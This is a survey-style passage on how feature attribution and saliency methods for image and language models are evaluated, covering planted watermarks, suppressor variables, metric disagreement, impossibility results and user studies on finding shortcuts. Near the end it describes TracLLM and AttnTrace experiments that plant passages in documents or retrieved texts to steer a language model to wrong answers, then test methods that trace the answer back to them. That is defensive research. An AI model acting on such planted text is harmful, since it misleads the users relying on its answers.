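A method can score well on a benchmark that plants a conspicuous watermark because the watermark is easy to find without the model. On the dog photographs, integrated gradients put 22% of their attribution on the watermark in the confounded models, compared with 12% expected by chance. The edge filter reached 19%, so about 7 of the 10 percentage points above chance require no information about the model.

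Recall has the same weakness, because a method that ranks bright or sharp-edged pixels first will recover much of the watermark whatever the model learned. The accuracy limit for random labels proves that the model relies on a planted feature, and a working backdoor proves that the trigger controls the answer, but neither proves that the attribution method found the feature because the model uses it. Researchers need controls in which the feature looks the same but plays a different role in the model's decision.

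| Control | What a high recall on the control means |
|---|---|
| An edge filter or the raw image, without a model | The feature is easy to find from the image alone |
| A model trained with the feature equally often in every class | The method highlights the feature even when it predicts nothing |
| A model trained without the feature | The method highlights a feature the model never learned |
| A second mark in the same image, equally visible but unrelated to the label | The method cannot tell the decisive mark from a decoy |

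If recall is 0.80 for the model that relies on a watermark and 0.75 for a balanced model, only the difference of 0.05 can be due to what the first model learned about the label. A balanced model may still react to the watermark, so researchers should also report how much its output changes when they add the watermark.

The decoy is the strictest control because it keeps the model, the image and the visibility the same. The uninformative articles in the beer reviews used by Zhou and colleagues were decoys. *Feature salience* recommends planting features that blend into the background. That would remove the advantage of edge filters, but a model may also rely less on a faint feature, so researchers would have to recheck its reliance at each level of visibility.

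### Inputs that help without predicting the label

A balanced watermark has no predictive value by itself, but a model can still benefit from detecting it and subtracting it from the fur underneath. The watermark would then be a suppressor.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, explain this with two features. The label y is either 1 or −1, and η is random noise:

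x₁ = y + η  x₂ = η

The model f = x₁ − x₂ removes the noise and is always right. A model that had only x₂ would be right half the time. If y = 1 and η = 3, the inputs are 4 and 3, and gradient times input gives them scores of 4 and −3. The suppressor, x₂, gets 43% of the absolute attribution.

It can also get more than the informative feature. If the noise in the two features has a correlation of c and standard deviations of s₁ and s₂, the best linear model has weights in the ratio

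w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

With c = 0.8, s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 1, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as the informative feature's, so keeping only the top-ranked features would not remove it. Wilming and colleagues show that gradients, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all give the suppressor a nonzero score in general. This improves their scores on deletion tests, because deleting the suppressor can reverse the model's answer. For example, if y = −1 and η = 3, the output is 2 − 3 = −1, and setting x₂ to zero raises it to 2.

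*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model needs the patient's age to judge whether a reading is unusual.

### Tetrominoes in smooth noise

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) tests attribution methods on images that contain many suppressors. Each 64-by-64-pixel image shows one or two tetrominoes (shapes made of four squares) on a noisy background. The shapes' pixels are the ground truth. In white noise, each background pixel varies independently and is useless to the model. In correlated noise, neighbouring pixels are similar, so the background around a shape can act as a suppressor.

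The suppressors help a model classify more accurately. In white noise, a linear classifier was right 89.7% of the time when the shape had a weight of 0.03 in the image. In correlated noise, it was right 100.0% of the time, though the shape was fainter, with a weight of 0.02.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe compared 16 attribution methods on up to three kinds of network. In one task the shapes have fixed positions, in another they move and rotate, and in a third the class depends on whether two shapes are both brighter or both darker than the background (an XOR rule). Most methods scored lower in correlated noise than in white noise. On the moving shapes and the XOR task in correlated noise, a simple edge filter beat nearly all the methods, probably because a sharp shape stands out from a smooth background. The researchers did not name a best method because results varied so much between tasks and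 networks.

Suppressors may not be the only reason for the lower scores, because the shapes were also fainter in most of the images with correlated noise. The moving shapes, for example, had a weight of 0.375 in correlated noise and 0.575 in white noise. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* keeps the weight at 0.2 in the XOR task while gradually replacing white noise with correlated noise. The established methods still got worse, which supports the suppressor explanation.

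### Taking suppressors out of the explanation

The same 2025 paper introduces PatternLocal, a method designed to give suppressors a score near zero:

1. Fit a weighted sum to the model's behavior around the input, as LIME does.
2. Apply the weights to training examples near the input, and call the result ỹ.
3. Score each feature by how closely it varies with ỹ:

score of feature i = Cov(xᵢ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

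Cov is the covariance, Var is the variance, and λ is a constant that keeps the scores stable. In the two-feature example, ỹ = x₁ − x₂ = y. The suppressor x₂ is pure noise and does not vary with y, so it scores 0, while x₁ scores 1 if λ is 0.

On the tetromino images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on the XOR task and on moving shapes in white noise. On moving shapes in correlated noise, edge filters did as well or better. The paper's second test uses brain scans with artificial lesions as the ground truth. In the table, distance is how far the attribution would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the longest distance in the image, so lower is better. The last two columns count only regions that score above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1.

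| Method | Distance, all regions | Mass accuracy, all regions | Distance, top regions | Mass accuracy, top regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 3% | 0.102 | 17% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 3% | 0.196 | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 11% | 0.166 | 46% |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.102 | 10% | 0.158 | 45% |
| Edge filter | 0.131 | 4% | 0.185 | 0% |

Across all regions, PatternLocal is barely better than LIME and worse than integrated gradients. In the top regions, PatternLocal has the smallest distance, but integrated gradients place a much larger share of their attribution on the lesions. That share varies widely between scans, with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points, so a user could not rely on it. The paper argues that people look mainly at the strongest regions. That is reasonable, but which method performs best then depends on the choice of threshold and metric.

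PatternLocal also had four settings tuned against the ground truth, compared with one for LIME and none for several other methods, so the comparison favors it. The method needs training images that line up with each other, as brain scans do.

### Is importance given to a suppressor an error?

Haufe and colleagues propose that a method should give a feature nonzero importance only if the feature, taken alone, is statistically related to the label. For most of the purposes people have in mind, they consider it an error to give importance to any other feature. Suppose a hiring model puts weight on an applicant's sex. The model may be using a link between sex and past hiring decisions, or it may be correcting a test score that is biased against one sex. An attribution score looks the same in both cases, although only the first is a reason to change the model.

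Others want explanations to describe the model, regardless of what the data look like. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) discusses this choice for the values that SHAP fills in for absent features. The interventional version draws these values independently of the features that are present, while the observational version draws only values that normally occur with them. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that only the interventional version guarantees a score of zero for a feature that never changes the output. By that standard, x₂ should receive credit because the model subtracts it.

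The 2020 paper concludes that neither version is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial. Switching to the observational version would not satisfy Haufe and colleagues, because Wilming and colleagues show that it also gives the suppressor a nonzero score.

The two sides have different changes in mind. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. In their simplified formula, C is the amount of carbohydrate eaten and Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise:

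glucose = 85 + 0.4 × C + 40 × Y + noise

The formula predicts a reading of 125 for both a healthy patient with C = 100 and a diabetic patient with C = 0, so a good model needs breakfast as an input. If the patient really eats more, glucose rises too, the model corrects for the meal, and the diagnosis stays the same. If a clerk changes only the recorded breakfast from 100 to 0, the reading stays at 125 and the diagnosis changes from healthy to diabetic.

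Breakfast is therefore no evidence about diabetes, but the recorded breakfast helped determine the model's answer. An attribution score for breakfast correctly identifies it as an input that drove the output, but is misleading when used to learn about the disease from the data. Sarpong and Commey likewise warn against reading attribution scores as the effects of outside interventions. In the breakfast example, ordinary Shapley values link a large breakfast to a lower risk of diabetes, which a reader could mistake for a health benefit. Martin and Haufe's version of Shapley values gives breakfast no importance, but it requires a diagram of what causes what, which developers rarely have for pixels or words.

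The statistical criterion also misses features that are related to the label only in combination. Suppose two features are each 1 or −1 at random and the label is their product. Neither feature alone is related to the label, but together they determine it. Martin and Haufe accept that testing features one at a time is not enough. The XOR task in XAI-TRIS has the same structure. Each shape is bright or dark equally often in both classes, so its pixels fail the criterion even though they are the ground truth.

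Accepting features that are informative only in combination would close the gap, but it would also mean accepting suppressors again. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) points out that the suppressor x₂ becomes informative about y once x₁ is known.

A test of which inputs drove a decision should include suppressors in its ground truth. Someone looking for shortcuts also needs to know whether the feature predicts the label. *Feature salience* describes an earlier proposal to combine a model with statistical tests of single features, and the same approach works for an audit.

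| | Feature alone predicts the label | Feature alone does not predict the label |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the feature changes the output | genuine sign or shortcut | suppressor, part of a combination, or unfamiliar input |
| Changing the feature does not change the output | unused or redundant information | probably irrelevant |

An auditor who sees a highlighted watermark can count how often it appears in each class. If it appears in 80% of one class and 20% of the other, the model could have learned to use it as a shortcut. Testing the model on images where the watermark is equally common in both classes shows how much the model depends on it. Both checks need labelled images but no further attribution maps.

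## Do the scores agree, and can any score certify a method?

The usual evidence for trusting a saliency method is how well it does on one or more metrics, the formulas that grade explanations. On long prompts, different methods did best on recall and deletion metrics. Psychologists have a similar problem with tests of intelligence or personality, because nobody can observe these traits directly. They therefore check whether a test is valid, meaning it measures what it is supposed to measure, and reliable, meaning it gives consistent results. A bathroom scale that always shows two kilograms too much is reliable but not valid. A scale that shows a different weight every minute cannot be valid, so checking reliability is useful even when nobody knows the true weight.

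### Three checks from psychological testing

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, treated each image as an examiner who grades the same set of attribution methods. They then made three checks:

1. Do the images agree on which methods are better?
2. Do the methods' grades rise and fall together from one image to the next?
3. Do different metrics agree about the same maps?

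Their model was a small convolutional network with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They explained its outputs for 10,000 test images with the gradient, gradient times input, a version of SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation), and used an edge filter as a comparison. Two of the metrics delete up to 100 of an image's 1,024 pixels and average the fall in the model's confidence. One starts with the highest-scored pixels, so a larger fall is better, and the other starts with the lowest-scored pixels, so a smaller fall is better. The third metric deletes one pixel at a time and correlates the falls in confidence with the pixels' attribution scores.

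For the first check, they computed Krippendorff's α, which compares how much the images disagree with how much they would disagree by chance:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The statistic α is 1 if the methods rank in the same order on every image and 0 if the orders are random. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The table shows α for deletion that starts with the highest-scored pixels.

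| Pixels deleted | Average colour as filler, with edge filter | Average colour, without edge filter | Random colours, with edge filter | Random colours, without edge filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 60 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

No metric exceeds 0.48. Agreement is lowest at 20 pixels, or 2% of the image, the budget closest to the sparse case. The edge filter nearly always ranks low on this metric, which raises α. Adding one obviously poor method therefore makes a metric look more reliable.

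A low α may mean that the metric is flawed, or that one method really does work better on frogs and another on ships. Either way, a method's average score poorly predicts whether its map of the next image will be better than another method's.

On the second check, the average correlation between methods was 0.47 to 0.67 for deletion from the top and only 0.13 to 0.18 for the single-pixel metric. The higher figures are not necessarily a good sign, because if the model loses confidence in an image whichever pixels are missing, every method scores well on that image.

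The third check produced the clearest failure. With the average colour as filler, gradient times input ranked first when deletion started from the top and last when it started from the bottom. The edge filter, which does not use the model, was among the best from the bottom. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that maps resembling edge filters give low scores to large areas of uniform colour, which the model can lose without much harm. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, point to redundancy as another cause. If a map marks only one of two copies of the decisive information, it scores poorly in deletion from the top but well in deletion from the bottom, which removes the marked copy last.

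Across images, the two deletion metrics had a correlation of 0.77 for SHAP and 0.16 for deep Taylor decomposition. As Tomsett and colleagues define the metrics, a high value is good on one and bad on the other, so even the 0.77 correlation is a sign of conflict. The images on which SHAP scored best when inputs were deleted from the top of its ranking tended to be those on which it scored worst when they were deleted from the bottom.

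These older figures come from one small network and one dataset. Tomsett and colleagues use them to illustrate that metrics can be unreliable, and advise researchers to repeat the checks on their own model and data.

### A more reliable metric that a single pixel can satisfy

*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) repeated the first two checks with metrics borrowed from classification. Each test image is a two-by-two mosaic of photographs, two of them from the target class, which is the class to be explained. Positive attribution counts as a true positive on the target-class photographs and as a false positive on the other two. Negative attribution on the other two counts as a true negative. Precision is the share of positive attribution that falls on the target-class photographs, and specificity is the share of attribution on the other two that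 is negative.

For ResNet-50, α for precision was 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on mosaics from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For VGG11, an older network, it stayed below 0.6. A metric that is reliable for one model and dataset may therefore be unreliable for another.

The methods' scores were mostly uncorrelated across images. The exception was mosaics of two similar mountain dog breeds, where several methods did badly on the same images. Fresz and colleagues summarise this by saying that the methods work individually but sometimes fail jointly. If so, comparing two methods' maps is a weak safeguard on difficult images, because both may be wrong.

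A metric can also be reliable without being useful. A method that highlights only a single pixel in one of the right photographs would get perfect precision on every mosaic. The metrics disagree with each other as well. B-cos networks, which are built to produce their own saliency maps, had high precision but specificity close to zero, because they give hardly any negative attribution.

### LATEC

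The largest comparison of metrics is LATEC, by Klein, Lüth and colleagues, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. It covers 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics, 11 of which are meant to measure faithfulness. The data are photographs, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, with 326,790 saliency maps and 378,000 grades. The table shows how six methods rank on photographs and other flat images, from 1 (best) to 17. Infidelity measures how badly the attribution scores predict changes in the output.

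| Method | Mean rank, 11 faithfulness metrics | Insertion | Deletion | ROAD | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 4.8 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Gradient SHAP | 5.9 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Guided backpropagation | 7.6 | 10 | 8 | 17 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.0 | 11 | 12 | 4 | 5 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 12.5 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 15 |
| LIME | 14.7 | 17 | 17 | 10 | 16 |

Guided backpropagation also ranks first among the 17 methods on two metrics that correlate attribution scores with changes in the output, but it ranks last on ROAD. A paper that used only one of these kinds of metric could therefore report it as either the best method or the worst, depending on the choice.

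Klein and colleagues tested whether the eleven faithfulness metrics gave a method ranks that were closer together than random ranks would be. They did in 44% of cases on average, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The share ranged from 0% for occlusion to 100% for Gradient SHAP. Some of this agreement may come from the metrics' design, because several are variants of the deletion test.

Metrics can agree without being valid. The three metrics for how simple a map looks agreed in every case, yet Klein and colleagues doubt all three, because the metrics treat each pixel separately and so rate Grad-CAM's compact patches as more complex than scattered single pixels.

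Rankings averaged over many images usually carried over from one dataset or network to another. This is compatible with the low α values that Tomsett and colleagues found for individual images, because averaging removes much of the variation that matters when judging a single map.

LATEC leaves out metrics that need a known region, so it cannot show which of its metrics come closest to the truth. Layer-wise relevance propagation ranks near the bottom in LATEC but was the best method in Arras and colleagues' tests on CLEVR-XAI, where the relevant object was known. This conflict makes it hard to accept a high mean rank as a substitute for ground truth. It does not prove that LATEC's metrics are wrong, because the two studies used different networks and settings, and Arras and colleagues chose theirs with the help of the ground truth.

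Metrics also disagree on newer models. *DocXEval* (2026) compared metrics on models that read documents as both text and images. One faithfulness metric correlated with others at about 0.5 to 0.65, but infidelity did not correlate with any of them. Sarpong and Commey conclude from such findings that researchers should use several metrics and report where the metrics disagree.

### Three metrics, three winners

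Some scores would disagree even if researchers measured everything without error. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this for infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, using a model with four features. The model outputs 20 when all four are present. Removing only feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. When only two features remain, the output is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for 2 and 3, 6 for 3 and 4, and 5 for 1 and 4.

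Infidelity here is the average squared difference between each feature's attribution score and the fall in output when that feature is removed. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two highest-scored features. Lower is better for infidelity and sufficiency, and higher is better for comprehensiveness.

| Explanation | Scores of features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
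|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

For example, keeping only features 2 and 3 leaves an output of 7, so B's sufficiency is 20 − 7 = 13. Removing them leaves features 1 and 4, with an output of 5, so its comprehensiveness is 20 − 5 = 15. Each explanation scores better on one metric. Any two of the metrics rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders.

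Each of the three explanations gets something right. A predicts what happens when one feature is removed, keeping B's top two features preserves more output than keeping A's or C's, and removing C's top two lowers the output the most. The example is artificial and does not show how often such reversals occur, but it shows that better measurement cannot always prevent them.

### What an explanation claims

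Shanklin and colleagues trace these conflicts to three choices that every such metric makes: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favor, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight metrics in terms of these choices, including the following five.

| Metric | Altered inputs | What counts in favor | How results are combined |
|---|---|---|---|
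| Infidelity | a chosen set of changes | the scores predict the change in output | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of features removed | larger total scores go with larger falls | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | selected features removed | a large fall | one comparison |
| Sufficiency | all other features removed | a high remaining output | one comparison |
| Insertion | top features restored step by step | a high output early on | average |

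ROAR does not fit the scheme, because it changes the model as well as the input.

In the view of Shanklin and colleagues, the metrics share the idea that a faithful explanation makes a correct claim about the model's behavior, but a list of scores does not specify which claim. It could mean that the output depends on the top features, that these features are enough to produce the output, or that each score predicts the effect of changing its feature. People have to decide which claim they need before they can choose a metric. This is more useful than averaging eleven metrics, which mixes the answers to different questions. But metrics can also disagree because they measure the same thing imperfectly, as can happen with two fillers for the same deleted pixels. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to distinguish this from a case where the metrics test different claims.

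Their case study is the notice that a US lender must send when it refuses credit. The notice must state the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rules requires them to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with Shapley values, which divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among factors such as credit history. The notice would then name the factors with the largest values.

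The notice should explain why the lender refused this applicant rather than approving the application, and help the applicant see what fell short. Both aims favor a reference that only just qualifies. One method in the official interpretation also compares applicants with those who scored at or just above the passing mark. The bank's researchers allow such a reference, but their example uses a stronger profile, set at the favorable 75th percentile of each feature.

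The purpose does not determine how to treat factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination. Two other factors act independently.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
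| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would work here but fail in the OR case, where correcting only one factor changes nothing.

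### The impossibility theorem

Attribution scores may not be able to support a claim even when it is the right one to make. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that scores from complete and linear methods, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, cannot reliably support some claims. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the reference, or its average output if there are many references. It is linear if its scores for a sum of models are the sums of its scores for each model.

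The reason is easiest to see in models with one input, x. If x is 2 and the reference is 0, completeness requires the score of x to equal the output at 2 minus the output at 0, regardless of the model's outputs between those two points.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score of x | Effect of raising x slightly above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to 1 at x = 1, then stays level | 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
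| Rises steadily by ½ per unit | 0 | 1 | 1 | output rises |
| Rises to 2 at x = 1, then falls steadily | 0 | 1 | 1 | output falls |

Now suppose that someone sees only the score and has to decide whether the model is sensitive to small changes in x. The score is 1 for both the first model, which is not sensitive, and the second, which is. Any decision rule must therefore answer "sensitive" with the same probability q for both. It is right about the second model with probability q and about the first with probability 1 − q. Its guaranteed success rates on the two kinds of model satisfy

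success on sensitive models + success on insensitive models ≤ 1

Guessing by coin toss also reaches a total of 1, so no rule based on these scores can guarantee better results. In models that add up one such curve per feature, SHAP and integrated gradients score each feature from its own curve, so the same ambiguity can affect every feature at once.

The theorem requires a class of models rich enough to contain such look-alikes. Neural networks easily qualify, but single weighted sums do not. In a weighted sum, if an input of x = 2 gets a score of 1 relative to a reference of 0, its weight must be ½, and that weight determines the effect of every change to the input.

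The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it, and it does distinguish the three models at x = 2. But it describes the model only very close to the input. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. They prove that gradients are uninformative if we know only that the model is differentiable, and that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees when their depth is unrestricted. Both become informative for simpler models, such as functions with low gradients and curvature or trees of limited depth.

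Suppose the gradient is 2 and we know the slope changes by at most 1 per unit of input. Raising the input by 0.5 must then raise the output by between 0.875 and 1.125. Without that limit on how fast the slope changes, the new output could be anything.

Very simple models cause a different problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-feature scores can fail with just one group of correlated features. In the AND version of the moderation model, for example, deleting "stupid", "idiot" or both lowers the output by 1. Each word needs a score of 1 to predict the effect of deleting it alone, but the two scores then add up to a predicted fall of 2 for deleting both. *Sum-of-Parts* also shows that scores for groups of features can avoid such failures.

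### Asking the model directly

The theorem limits only what people can infer from attribution scores, so they can still learn about a model in other ways. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which can work better than more complex attribution methods. To find out whether a timestamp affects a diagnosis, a developer can replace it with random alternatives and rerun the model each time. If 1% of possible replacements would change the diagnosis, the chance that 500 random replacements include at least one of them is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%.

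Direct queries work best when someone already suspects a particular feature. A prompt of 1,000 tokens allows 1,000 deletions of one token but 499,500 deletions of two, and in the OR case only deleting both tokens has an effect. An attribution method can suggest which features to test, even if its scores are not proof by themselves. Recall at a small budget is therefore a sensible way to grade the method, because direct queries can rule out false suggestions, but a feature that nobody suggests won't be tested.

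### Do tests with planted features survive?

The theorem is compatible with the results on planted features. It concerns guarantees for every model in a rich class, whereas Bastings and colleagues, for example, measured how well methods find single planted tokens in models that demonstrably used them. The theorem does not establish how often trained networks resemble its worst cases.

It also concerns a different claim. In the first of the three one-input models, a small change at x = 2 has no effect, but raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. A score of 1 therefore correctly measures what x contributed compared with its absence, though it is wrong as a measure of sensitivity. Most tests with planted features assess contribution.

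The weak point in certifying a method is the step from the tested models to a new one. In Bastings and colleagues' tests, the gradient norm succeeded on BERT but not on the LSTM. Günther and colleagues make clear that developers could justify the step if they knew a limit on how complicated the new model's behavior can be, but developers rarely know such a limit for a large network. Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run with the same architecture and similar data, which makes the tested and new models more alike but does not guarantee that the method will work on the new one.

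Even retraining the same architecture can change which ranking of features is correct. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. A complete ranking is one with no ties. If two words always occur together, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first and another an equally accurate model that relies on the second. A ranking that stays the same across both runs must either tie the two words or misdescribe at least one of the models. A developer who retrains a model therefore has to test the attribution method again, even if it passed on the previous version.

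## Do good scores mean that a person can find an unknown fault?

Researchers who plant a watermark for a benchmark know what it looks like, which images contain it and which class it indicates. An auditor who receives a finished model knows none of this, and the model may not have a fault. High accuracy does not rule out a fault, because test images often contain the same misleading correlations as the training images (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026).

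The auditor also has to look at the right image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier that learned to recognise sheep by a red patch in the training photographs, and so often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A Grad-CAM map of such a mistake cannot show the patch, because the patch is not in the image. Tracing the prediction back to the most influential training images revealed the patch.

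A shortcut may also be rare, as *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes. If it appears in 2% of the images, an auditor who inspects the maps of 20 random images has only a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of seeing it. That paper therefore summarises the maps of many images in a table of image regions. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) describes an older approach that groups similar maps for people to inspect.

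### Maps that showed the fault, and people who were unsure

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a small network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network classified 97% of the backgrounds correctly without animals in them, so it had learned to use the backgrounds, though it may also have used the animals.

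They compared the maps of 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that gives all the credit to the background, using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. A second ideal map weighted the background by the method's own attribution for the background alone, and all 15 methods scored at least 0.78 against it. That comparison is lenient because it partly compares a method with itself. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, scored 0.98 against the second map but only 0.08 against the first.

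For the user study, Adebayo and colleagues trained other networks to recognise ten dog breeds. To make the faulty version, they gave each breed its own background in the training photographs, such as a canyon for beagles. The 54 participants, most of whom had some experience with machine learning, acted as quality testers for a company that sells the classifier. They saw photographs, predictions and saliency maps, and rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table shows the mean ratings.

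| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, participants rated the faulty model much lower than the normal one, and most said the maps did not highlight what they expected. But opinions varied widely, and some still recommended the faulty model. With integrated gradients, participants rated the faulty model slightly higher than the normal one.

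Participants rejected a model trained on random labels much more firmly, mainly because its predictions were wrong. They had no such clue with the model that relied on backgrounds, because the test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training photographs. It is also unclear how much the maps helped, because the study compared the three kinds of map only with one another, and some participants may have noticed the odd backgrounds in the photographs themselves.

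### Known and unknown shortcuts

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) later tested known and unknown shortcuts separately in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to a single class of images, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. To check whether a model relied on the shortcut, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They called a model faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the shortcut's class, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every shortcut and class.

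For a known shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues generated attribution maps for images that contained it and compared them with an ideal map that highlights only the shortcut. They did the same for normal models, whose maps should not resemble the ideal one. The table shows the structural similarity to the ideal map for the tag. They regard values of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and values above 0.75 as high.

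| Images | Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays | normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | relies on the tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knee X-rays | normal | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
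| Dogs | normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag for both the faulty and the normal models. On the dog photographs, the gradient's map was closer to the ideal map for the normal model than for the faulty one. An auditor who took a highlighted tag as proof of a fault would reject many normal models. *Feature salience* found the same problem with conspicuous watermarks. Large areas that are blank in both a model's map and the ideal map may raise all of these similarities, but they would not explain why the two kinds of model get such similar scores.

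The methods did worse on the blurred background, with similarities of 0.13 to 0.35 for the models that relied on it. An appendix table gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Adebayo and colleagues simulated an unknown shortcut by explaining images that did not contain it, then compared the faulty model's maps with a normal model's. If the maps were very similar, they would give an auditor no warning. When the shortcut was a tag on hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other methods. They conclude that the methods do not reveal the fault, but on their own scale these lower values mean that the maps looked quite different. The conclusion is still plausible because an auditor usually has no normal model for comparison. Comparing the maps of two normal models would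 show how much of the difference is ordinary variation between training runs.

Adebayo and colleagues ran a user study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. They warned only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. They tested SmoothGrad, TCAV and influence functions. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as "hospital tag", and influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction. The table shows participants' median willingness to recommend a dog-breed model, on a scale from 1 to 5.

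| Shown to participants | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had received a warning and used TCAV rejected the faulty model. SmoothGrad lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, whether or not participants had been warned. The maps therefore raised some doubt but did not lead participants to reject the model. Influence functions also lowered the faulty model's rating to 3, but the normal model received the same rating, so the lower rating doesn't show that participants had detected the fault.

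### Which passage caused the wrong answer?

In some investigations, people already know that something went wrong and only have to find the cause. For example, Google's AI search once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because the text it drew on included a joke from Reddit. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) cites this case as a reason to trace a language model's answer to particular passages in its input.

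To test such tracing, they planted passages that lead a model to a wrong answer. One set of tests used documents of about 11,000 words, divided into passages of 100 words, with the planted text in five places. Another used 50 retrieved texts, usually with five planted ones among them. Every method selected five passages. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with a newer method. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one dataset of each kind.

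| Method | Precision, long documents | Recall, long documents | Precision and recall, retrieved texts | Seconds per long document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 9 |
| Removing one passage at a time | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 192 |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 2 |
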